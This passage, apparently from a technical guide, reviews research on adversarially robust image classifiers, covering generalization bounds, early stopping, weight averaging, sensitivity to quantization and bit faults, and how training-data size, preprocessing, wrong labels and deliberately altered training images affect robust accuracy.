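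In contrast, He and colleagues derive bounds in which the entire gap shrinks as data are added, although the gap is larger the more adversarial training increases the gradients. They treat the random variation between gradients as noise with a known distribution. Such noise can hide the effect of one example, which probably explains why their bounds have no term that remains with unlimited data. Whether more data can remove the instability therefore depends partly on each bound's assumptions.

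### Early stopping

All the bounds grow with the length of training, but stopping too soon leaves the network poorly trained. Xiao and colleagues add a standard limit on this second kind of error and find the best compromise. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the step sizes should add up to

D / √(Lη + 2L²/n)

With the same illustrative constants and D = 1, this is about 4 for adversarial training and 158 for standard training. By this calculation, adversarial training should stop about 40 times sooner.

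Since D and the other constants are unknown in practice, the developer has to choose the stopping point by measurement:

1. Set aside some training examples, for instance 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000.
2. After each pass through the rest, attack the held-out examples and record the model's robust accuracy on them.
3. Keep a copy of the weights whenever this accuracy reaches a new high.
4. At the end, deploy the last copy kept.

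Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% robust test accuracy this way with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Choosing the best copy using the test set gave only slightly more, 53.3%, and would make the reported accuracy unreliable. Attacking 1,000 held-out images adds about 2% to the computation for a pass over the other 49,000.

They also compared early stopping with other common remedies for overfitting, using the same kind of network and tuning each remedy's settings.

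| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% (at the chosen point) | 53.3% |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on the sum of squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Masking part of each image | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Blending pairs of images and labels | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images labelled by a standard model | 52.9% | 59.8% |

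None of the other methods ended training with higher robust accuracy than early stopping. Training with extra images produced by far the highest peak robust accuracy, and the network showed no severe robust overfitting. But its accuracy varied widely between passes, so the developer still needs held-out images to choose a good copy of the network.

### Weight averaging

A developer can deploy an average of the weights from many points in training instead of the final weights. Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging over the whole run halves their bound on the generalization gap. In the proof, the distance between two runs can grow steadily from zero to its final limit, so its average over the run is half that limit. With the constants used earlier, the added term falls from 0.63 to 0.31, though more data still do not reduce it. Averaging does not change the limit on the error from incomplete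 training.

In practice, developers usually keep a running average of the weights, moving it slightly towards the current weights at regular intervals. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a method closely related to weight averaging on CIFAR-10 and varied how quickly the average follows the weights. Robust accuracy rose from 56.86% without averaging to 63.17% with the slowest average they tried. The gain over an early-stopped network would probably be smaller, because the result without averaging was close to that of ordinary training, which suffers from robust overfitting.

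### A uniformly stable algorithm

The 2024 paper also proposes a method, Moreau envelope-A, whose bound shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The method keeps two sets of weights, the working weights w and an anchor u that changes more slowly.

1. Train w on the adversarial loss plus a penalty of (p/2) × ‖w − u‖², which pulls w towards the anchor.
2. After a fixed number of updates, usually one pass through the data, move the anchor part of the way towards w.
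3. Repeat both steps until training ends, then deploy the anchor.

The penalty limits how much replacing one example can change the result of training, even though the attack can still change abruptly. Suppose training finds the exact minimum in step 1 and the adversarial loss is convex. Replacing one of n examples changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. Because of the penalty, the total gradient changes by at least p for each unit that w moves. The minimum can therefore move by at most 2L/(np), or 0.00004 with L = p = 1 and 50,000 examples.

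The anchor's updates are stable because the lowest value that step 1 can reach is a smooth function of the anchor, even though the adversarial loss itself is not smooth. Moving the anchor towards w is a gradient step on this function, so the argument for standard training applies. The resulting bound is of the same order as for standard training, about 0.0004 in the worked example, and goes to zero as the training set grows. A similar result holds for some non-convex losses if the penalty is strong enough to make the problem in step 1 convex.

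Xiao and colleagues tested the idea on a simple problem with no attacker. They used a convex loss with kinks, the sum of absolute differences between the weights and a random point in ten dimensions. As the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, the generalization gap approached zero with the new method but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A lack of smoothness can therefore cause a lasting gap in practice as well as in theory.

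The guarantee requires much more training than anyone would do on a real network. Step 1 has to come very close to the minimum, which takes on the order of n² updates. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion single-example updates, while 200 passes through the data provide 10 million. Any benefit for neural networks therefore has to be measured experimentally. The next table gives the robust accuracy of a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. Some of the baseline results come from an earlier study.

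| Training loss and data | Ordinary training | Moreau envelope-A |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Adversarial loss, extra images | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The method adds less than 1 point with the usual adversarial loss and about 3.3 points with TRADES. Extra images add about 7.5 points in every case. The paper presents this as support for the theory, because the two gains add together, like separate terms in a bound. But in the worked example, the term that data can reduce is over 1,500 times smaller than the other, so more data should hardly help. The actual constants must be very different, or the bound must greatly overstate the part that data cannot reduce.

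Most of the method's gain seems to come from averaging. The anchor is a running average of the working weights, and with p = 0 the method becomes ordinary weight averaging. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, p = 0 gave 63.17% robust accuracy, and values of p from 0.00001 to 100,000 gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no clear trend. A developer who already averages weights and stops early would therefore gain little from adding the penalty, and would probably gain more robust accuracy from extra training images.

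## Checking sensitivity to small changes in the weights

A deployed model's weights may differ from those that training produced, because developers often compress a network before deploying it and hardware can add errors. Robust accuracy measured on the original weights may therefore overstate the deployed model's robust accuracy.

### Why weights change after training

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. If the weights range from −1 to 1, 8 bits give 256 levels, and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits, which give 16 levels, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, to save memory or computation.

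Hardware faults can change single weights much more. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) studies chips run at low voltage, which saves energy but flips some stored bits. Flipping the last bit of an 8-bit weight moves the weight by one level, but flipping the first moves it by 128, half of the range. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random flips in 3 of every 10,000 bits occasionally ruined a small language model. In some of those cases, one particular flipped bit was enough to ruin the model.

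Standard networks are also sensitive to weight changes. Analog chips store weights as electrical conductances, which are never exact. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, simulated this imprecision by adding random noise to the weights of an 18-layer standard network, in proportion to the size of the weights. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.3% without noise to 77.2% at a noise level of 0.02, 56.2% at 0.05 and 47.1% at 0.07.

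### Flat and sharp minima

The robust loss is the average loss under attack. A minimum of this loss is flat if the loss rises only a little when the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its robust loss has two minima, one flat and one sharp. At a distance d from the minimum, the loss is 0.30 + d² for the flat one and 0.25 + 50d² for the sharp one. Ordinary training favors the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. But if rounding moves the weight by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.31 at the flat minimum and 0.75 at the sharp one.

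Flatness may also help on new data. The weights that minimize the loss on test examples differ slightly from those that minimize it on training examples, and at a sharp minimum this difference raises the test loss considerably.

Measurements of flatness have to account for the size of the weights because, as with the linear classifier described earlier, rescaling the weights can change the effect of an error without changing any prediction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that a common measure of curvature was 1,990 for their network, 505 after they scaled the weights up and 7,936 after they scaled them down, even though the network was equally robust each time.

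They solved this by limiting each layer's change relative to the layer's own weights:

‖ν_l‖ ≤ ξ × ‖w_l‖

Here w_l is the vector of weights in layer l, ν_l is the change to it, and ξ is the limit on the length of ν_l relative to the length of w_l. With ξ = 0.5, ν_l can be up to half as long as w_l.

### How flatness tracks robust accuracy

Stutz and colleagues measured how much random weight changes raise the robust loss on test images:

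average over ν of [robust loss at w + ν] − robust loss at w

They averaged over ten random changes to the weights with ξ = 0.5 and ran the PGD attack again for each changed network. Reusing attacks computed for the original weights would have underestimated the loss.

They also searched for the worst weight change, with ξ = 0.00075. This limit can be hundreds of times smaller than the one for random changes because random changes do far less damage than the worst one, as is also true of changes to the input. According to a formula in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a small random change to a million weights typically has about a thousandth of the effect of the worst change of the same length.

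Stutz's group trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks with many variants of adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows some of them, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last two columns were measured at the end of training, and lower values mean flatter minima.

| Training | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping | Rise in loss, random changes | Rise in loss, worst change |
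|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the models tested, networks with a lower robust loss had flatter minima. The correlation was 0.85 when flatness was measured with random weight changes and 0.54 when it was measured with worst-case changes. During ordinary adversarial training, the minimum became sharper as soon as robust overfitting began, so early stopping also selects a flatter minimum.

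Much of this relationship seems to come from overfitting. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training comes within about a percentage point of the robust accuracy of TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation. A flat minimum also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. Entropy-SGD has the flattest minimum in the table when the weights are changed randomly, but the lowest robust accuracy with early stopping.

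The measure also depends on a network's confidence. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the output scores without changing any prediction, but confident wrong answers then add more to the loss. Scaling ν to the weights does not correct for this. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, almost halves the rise in loss under random changes but adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy at the end of training. Comparisons of robust and standard models should therefore use accuracy rather than loss, especially because many robust models are underconfident.

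### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the inputs during training to find flat minima. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) introduced the method. It limits the length of v, the change to each layer's weights, to a fraction γ of the length of those weights, often 0.005.

1. Attack each image in the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights w.
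2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that raises this loss, up to the limit. The weights are now w + v.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, and use it to update the weights as in ordinary training.
4. Subtract v, so that only the update from step 3 remains.

Training changes each input image separately but applies one weight change to the whole batch. In the example with two minima, a weight change of up to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.31 at the flat minimum and from 0.25 to 0.75 at the sharp one, so training favours the flat minimum. Step 2 adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that ten-step PGD already uses, and training takes about 8% longer.

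The next table gives the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network under 20-step PGD, at its best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, best / end | With weight perturbation, best / end |
|---|---|---|
| Street-number photographs | 53.4% / 44.5% | 59.1% / 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% / 44.4% | 55.4% / 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% / 20.8% | 30.7% / 30.3% |

The gain is about 10 points at the end of training but only 2.6 to 5.8 points at the best checkpoint. For larger CIFAR-10 networks tested with AutoAttack, adding the method to five existing training methods raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to reducing robust overfitting. It also finds that large weight perturbations during training lower even the best robust accuracy,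 perhaps because the network has to use some of its capacity to resist them.

The method improves robustness to input changes, but it does not necessarily prepare a network for compression or faults. Coarse rounding or a flipped leading bit can cause changes far larger than the method's limit of 0.5% of each layer's weights.

### Why robust accuracy falls before clean accuracy

A robust model's robust accuracy can fall quickly when its weights change, even if the model is no more sensitive to those changes than a standard one. An attack uses up part of the margin that would otherwise absorb weight errors. For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) keeps its prediction as long as no weight is off by more than 1.14. If an attacker who adapts to the altered weights can also change each input coordinate by up to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.69.

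Results differ on how much random noise must be added to the weights to raise the robust loss. Wu and colleagues saw a clear increase only when the noise was as large as the weights, whereas Stutz and colleagues measured a rise of 1.21 at half that size in an overfitted network. Both groups found that carefully chosen weight changes do damage at a tiny fraction of these sizes. These experiments compare robust networks with each other, so they cannot show whether standard networks are less sensitive.

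There is some reason to suspect that robust networks are more sensitive to small weight changes than standard ones. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how far weight errors can move a network's scores. Errors of up to e in each of the last layer's weights change the difference between two class scores by at most 2e times the sum of the layer's inputs. A prediction is safe if its lead over every other class is larger than that. Underconfident robust networks often have smaller leads, which would make their predictions easier to change. But their layer inputs could be smaller too, so only measurement can settle the question.

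### Comparisons with standard models

*NeuralFuse* (2023) includes a fairly direct comparison of a robust CIFAR-10 network with standard ones. It tests the networks with 8-bit weights after flipping a random 0.5% or 1% of the bits. The robust network has 18 layers and was trained with adversarial weight perturbation.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no errors | With 0.5% bit errors | With 1% bit errors |
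|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, PreAct ResNet-18 | 89.7% | 63.2% | 23.0% |
| Standard, ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 70.1% | 38.9% |
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 61.0% | 26.1% |
| Standard, VGG-19 | 90.5% | 64.2% | 36.0% |

With 1% bit errors, the robust network loses 66.7 points and the standard ResNet-18 loses 53.7. *NeuralFuse* presents this as evidence that the robust network handles bit errors poorly. But the two networks have slightly different architectures, and architecture has a large effect on the loss. The standard ResNet-50 loses 66.5 points, nearly as many as the robust network. The results also have a spread of roughly 10 points.

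It is also unclear how robust this network was. Its clean accuracy exceeds that of all five larger networks that Wu's group trained with weight perturbation at 8/255, which suggests a smaller perturbation budget. The comparison covers only accuracy on unattacked images, so it does not show how well the network resisted attack after the bit errors.

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, set random weights to zero, as random pruning does. As the share of zeroed weights rose from 50% to 90%, accuracy dropped by 26.93% in a TRADES network and by 1.14% in a network trained with Tikhonov regularization, which here mainly keeps weights small. This comparison favours the regularized network, because zeroing a weight that is already close to zero changes little.

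For the standard network, Duddu's group relied on indirect evidence, the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.2 points for TRADES and 9.3 for the standard network, but on Fashion-MNIST the two gaps differed by less than a point. This gap measures overfitting, and a network can overfit without being especially sensitive to faults. The group also compared the spread of the weights, but rescaling the layers can change that spread without changing the outputs.

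Some robustness can survive severe rounding if the developer trains for it. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests a defence against adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image, at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. At 2 bits, the patches succeeded 23.7% of the time against this defence, much less often than against two competing ones. This result does not show whether rounding reduces accuracy more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

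There is only weak evidence that robust models are more sensitive to weight changes than standard models. The bit-error and zeroed-weight experiments suggest that they are, but neither isolates the effect of adversarial training.

### A test to run before compression

A developer can make the missing comparison for their own model.

1. Train a standard and a robust network with the same architecture, data and batch size, using several random seeds for each.
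2. Round both to 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 bits, or prune the same share of weights from both. For faulty or analog hardware, add random bit errors or noise at several levels, scaled to each layer's weights.
3. Repeat each random setting at least ten times, and record the worst result as well as the average.
4. Measure clean accuracy for both networks at every setting, and count how many predictions differ from those of the unchanged network.
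5. Measure robust accuracy for both networks with a new attack on each changed version.

If results vary by about 10 points between draws, ten draws determine the average to within about 3 points and a hundred to within about 1. The worst result matters because a rare fault can disable a model that does well on average. The settings should also include rounding and faults together. In the *NeuralFuse* experiments, rounding the standard ResNet-18 from 8 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on its own, but from 70.1% to 26.3% when there were 0.5% bit errors.

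If the compressed network rounds its internal signals as well as its weights, the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, so the attack in step 5 needs a smooth substitute for the rounding, like the one used against MeanSparse. On noisy hardware, the developer should hold each noise draw fixed during the attack, then test the result on new draws.

The robust network is more fragile to small weight changes if its clean accuracy falls further than the standard network's and the difference exceeds the variation between draws and seeds. If only its robust accuracy falls too far, the developer can keep more bits, choose a checkpoint from before robust overfitting, or train with weight noise. Jacobson and colleagues trained their standard network with a noise level slightly above 0.07, which raised its accuracy at 0.07 from 47.1% to 61.4% but lowered its accuracy without noise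 by 2.3 points. In a robust network, such training could also lower robust accuracy, so the developer would need to measure it again.

The decision to deploy should then depend on the accuracies of the compressed models. For the CIFAR-10 pair considered earlier, the robust model made fewer errors overall than the standard model once attackers altered more than 3.4% of inputs. If compression left the standard model unchanged but lowered the robust model's clean accuracy by 2 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 10, that threshold would rise to 7.0%.

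## Choosing, preparing and vetting the training data

Before training, a developer decides how many examples to collect, how to process them and how carefully to check their labels and origin. These decisions can change robust accuracy by tens of percentage points while clean accuracy hardly changes. A dataset that works well for training a standard model may therefore be poorly suited to training a robust one.

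### How many examples robust training needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a task on which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for high robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1, and the jth of d features comes from a normal distribution with mean yθ_j and standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical θ_j has a magnitude of about 1, and σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d.

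Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every θ_j is +1 or −1. Multiplying a single training example by its label gives weights equal to θ plus noise about five times as large. When these weights are applied to a new example, the signal adds up across features while the noise mostly cancels. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

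An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 lowers that score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum, which is about 40,700, so the score drops by about 10,200 and robust accuracy is just under 50%. Averaging four training examples halves the noise, which reduces the drop to about 5,400 and raises robust accuracy above 99.9%.

Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε gains roughly ε times this noise per feature, so the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²σ². If σ grows with the fourth root of the number of features, d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d. With a hundred times as many features, one example would still be enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy would require about ten times as many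 examples as before.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, the expected robust error of any classifier is close to 50%. This lower bound assumes that σ is a fixed multiple of the fourth root of d and that θ is random. The matching upper bound applies to budgets up to 0.25. For budgets up to 0.025 when d is 10,000, a single example is enough for robust accuracy too.

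How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST is similar because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, and adding a rounding step reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. As a training set of street-number photographs grew, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

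### When more data lower clean accuracy

More training data can also make a robust model worse on unaltered inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study normally distributed features with a linear loss, which is minus the score in favour of the correct class. They cap the size of each weight at W. Their result depends on how the perturbation budget ε compares with μ, the distance of each class's mean from zero:

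- If ε is well below μ, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- If ε is just below μ, the clean loss falls, then rises for a while, then falls again.
- If ε is above μ, the clean loss rises with more data once the training set is large enough.

A case with one feature shows why a large budget ε has this effect. Let u be the average of label times feature over the training set. The best robust weight is W if u is greater than ε, and −W if u is less than −ε. Otherwise an attacker could cancel the feature's contribution, so the best weight is zero. The clean loss is −μ times the average weight.

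With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the average weight on the feature is 30% of W for 4 training examples, 16% for 16 and 0.6% for 100. The feature sometimes looks stronger than it is in a small sample, so training uses it, and it helps on unaltered inputs. A large sample shows that the attacker can overpower the feature. With ε = 0.5, the average weight rises with sample size, from 62% of W for 4 examples to 84% for 16 and 99% for 100.

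The same calculation casts doubt on the middle case. Whenever ε is below μ, more data make u more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the clean loss can only fall. Min and colleagues plot a temporary rise in a one-feature simulation, but that rise does not follow from their definition of the robust classifier. Either the definition or the theorem probably contains an error.

A linear loss does not measure accuracy, so the paper adds an example that does. At each whole-number position along a line, there is one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can vary with position, and training keeps that height as close to zero as possible without adding robust errors. Before training, the boundary is at zero and classifies every point correctly.

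Suppose an attacker's budget, the distance it can move a point, is more than 2μ. To protect a positive training point, the classifier has to lower its boundary at that position below the opposite negative point, which it then misclassifies. The classifier gets one of the two points wrong at every position in the training set, so clean accuracy falls from 100% towards 50% as the training set grows. This example is artificial, but in both tasks extra data clearly do harm only when the budget is too large for the distance between the classes. A developer whose robust model loses clean accuracy as data are added should therefore check the budget first.

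### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few training examples, adversarial training can produce lower robust accuracy than standard training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than features. One feature carries the signal and equals +r/2 or −r/2, depending on the class. The others are random noise. The attacker can change only the signal feature, and by less than r/2, so its sign still gives the correct label.

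With r = 12, 1,000 features and 50 training examples, the signal places each example 6 units from the boundary. The noise features can also separate the training examples, by about √(1,000/50), or 4.5 units, because 50 random points in so many dimensions are far apart. Standard training maximizes the margin, so it weights signal and noise in the ratio 6 to 4.5.

If the training attack moves the signal by 4, each example seems to be only 2 units from the boundary, and the ratio becomes 2 to 4.5. Adversarial training then makes the classifier less sensitive to the signal, so it depends mainly on noise that will not help with new examples. When an attacker moves the signal by 4 at test time, the adversarially trained classifier's error is about 19%, compared with about 0.4% for the standard classifier.

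Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with image attacks that hide part of the object. When they attacked networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with black masks of 2 × 2 pixels, adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than standard training on small subsets and higher on large ones. In tests on pictures of water birds and land birds, where the attacker could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training did harm with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. With motion blur, it did harm with 20 images and helped with 50. Stopping training early did not prevent the harm.

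The paper's theorem requires an attack that concentrates on the true signal. The paper does not show the effect for the usual ℓ∞ attacks, which spread small changes over all the pixels. The result is most relevant to developers who train against stickers, shadows or blur with only a few dozen or a few hundred images.

### How preprocessing changes robust accuracy

Two versions of a dataset can look the same to people and give standard models the same accuracy, yet lead to very different robust accuracy. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed how images represent brightness, then trained and tested new networks on each version.

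They made MNIST less black and white by smoothing it, which adds grey around the edges of the digits. They made CIFAR-10 more extreme by saturating it, which pushes each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, away from the middle:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.17 and 0.83, and at an infinite level every pixel becomes 0 or 1. The table shows some of the results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD perturbations of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

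| Version of the dataset | Standard model, clean accuracy | Robust model, clean accuracy | Robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothing level 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothing level 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
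| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite saturation | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between saturation levels 1 and 8, the standard model's accuracy stays within about two points, while robust accuracy rises from 33.0% to 78.1%. Only very high saturation removes enough information to make the task harder for a standard model.

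Ding and colleagues explain the difference by considering the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy. A reversible transformation of the data doesn't change that accuracy, because a classifier can undo the transformation and then answer as before. But the transformation changes the distances between inputs, and since the perturbation budget is a distance, the classifier's robust accuracy can change.

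In one example, each of d features is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 8/255 succeeds only if the first feature is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of 6.3% of inputs. A reversible transformation can then rearrange the inputs so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the features exceeds d/2. With 3,072 features, the attacker can move this sum by up to 96, but its standard deviation is only 16. Almost every input is now vulnerable, although the best classifier still makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

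Adding saturation to a deployed model cannot be expected to raise its robust accuracy by 35 points, because Ding's group attacked the images after saturating them, whereas a real attacker may alter the original image. At level 8, raising an original pixel value from 0.5 by 8/255 moves the saturated value from 0.5 to 0.75, eight times as far. The 78.1% is therefore not evidence of robustness to an attacker who alters the image before saturation.

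The brightness of a dataset's images can also affect how accurate and robust a model becomes. Ding's group brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power. Clean accuracy hardly changed after standard training, but after adversarial training both clean and robust accuracy varied widely. Images from two cameras with different exposure settings could therefore lead to different robust accuracy, even if the developer trains a new model for each camera.

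A dataset that is harder for standard models can be easier for robust ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard network had 92.7% clean accuracy and a robust network had 65.3% robust accuracy. When the images showed only the outlines of the clothes, clean accuracy for the standard network fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy for the robust network rose to 86.6%.

Ding and colleagues found no single property of the images that explains these results. Saturated pixels lie near the limits of the allowed range, which leaves the attacker less room, but removing those limits hardly changed robust accuracy. Distances between classes correlate with robust accuracy but do not determine it. Three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between neighbouring classes had robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%. A developer therefore has to train and attack a model to measure the effect of preprocessing.

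### How wrong labels reduce robustness

A network that fits a wrong label gives a wrong answer at one point surrounded by correctly labelled examples. Few new inputs land there, so clean accuracy barely drops, but an attacker can move nearby inputs onto that point. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) makes this argument for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and concludes that with enough data, the regions of wrong answers are too small to affect clean accuracy, yet adversarial examples are abundant.

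*How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many training examples it takes for a few wrong labels to make nearly every input vulnerable. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong at random. With 76,000 training examples, each cluster contains 7.6 wrong labels on average. The chance that a given cluster has none is about 0.05%, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 clusters have at least one.

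Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. If a classifier fits all the training labels, an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore make it fail on every input by moving the input to the wrongly labelled example in its cluster. This holds for any type of classifier, even one that is correct everywhere except at those isolated examples.

When the budget is small, the theorem applies only if the examples are very similar to one another, and photographs of different objects rarely are. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to all data in a bounded region. It also proves that random wrong labels do about as much harm as the most damaging choice of wrong labels, given slightly more data and a slightly larger budget. In its experiments, naturally occurring label errors did less harm than random ones.

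Sanyal's group tested the effect of wrong labels on real images by assigning random labels to part of MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the share of random labels grew, errors rose sharply under attack but much more slowly on clean images. In a simpler task built from two MNIST digits, most adversarial examples were close to wrongly labelled training examples in the network's internal representation. This network classified the correctly labelled examples well after 20 iterations but fitted the wrong labels only by iteration 160, so stopping training early can prevent some of the harm.

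Wrong labels seem to do harm only if the model fits them. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), flipping enough labels made a perfect fit impossible and lowered the error under attack. The paper does not recommend adding wrong labels, because training with a well-chosen penalty on the weights always did better than training without one.

The experiments with random labels measured robustness in standard networks, so they do not show how much robust accuracy an adversarially trained network would lose. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training keeps a network from fitting some wrong labels, but the effect is modest. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, which would make about 8,100 labels wrong, since a random label is correct one time in ten. A standard network fitted all of the wrong labels. An adversarially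 trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had wrong labels, so it still fitted about 7,100 wrong labels.

Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual images that are correctly labelled, such as a rare kind of cat. A network cannot easily distinguish such an image from a dog mislabelled as a cat. Since similar rare cats may appear in the test set, failing to fit them contributes to the loss of clean accuracy.

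### Altered training data and clean accuracy

Someone who supplies training data can make it harmful by slightly changing the images, even if every label is correct. Robust models are less fragile than standard ones when the changes are meant to lower clean accuracy. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 after altering every training image by up to 8/255, in six different ways.

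| Training | Clean accuracy, unaltered training data | Clean accuracy, altered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 9.4% to 61.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.2% | 82.8% to 86.7% |
| Random noise | 94.3% | 10.5% to 63.4% |

The standard network learns the added patterns, which are missing from the test images. Adversarial training protects against this because each original image lies within 8/255 of its altered version. A network that correctly classifies every image within 8/255 of the altered version must also correctly classify the original. The clean loss on the original data therefore cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the altered data, as long as the training budget is at least as large as the alteration.

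Adding unaltered images to the training set also helps, and Tao and colleagues recommend doing both. Filtering out the altered images is less useful because these images have correct labels and still contain information about the task. If someone has altered the whole dataset, filtering leaves nothing to train on.

### Altered training data and robust accuracy

The guarantee for clean accuracy does not extend to robust accuracy. A follow-up by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, shows that altering the training data can weaken a robust model by strengthening non-robust features, which help predict the label but which an attacker can easily reverse.

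In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, the training attack shifts each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so a robust model learns not to use the feature. Suppose someone has raised the feature's mean to 0.09 in the training data. The training attack now lowers it only to 0.03, so the feature still seems reliable and the model learns to use it. In real inputs the mean is still 0.03, and an attacker can shift it to −0.03 as before.

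Tao and colleagues applied this idea to four image datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They altered each training image by up to 8/255, ran adversarial training with the same limit, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unaltered / altered training data | Robust accuracy, unaltered / altered training data |
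|---|---|---|
| Street-number photographs | 93.95% / 96.06% | 50.50% / 35.43% |
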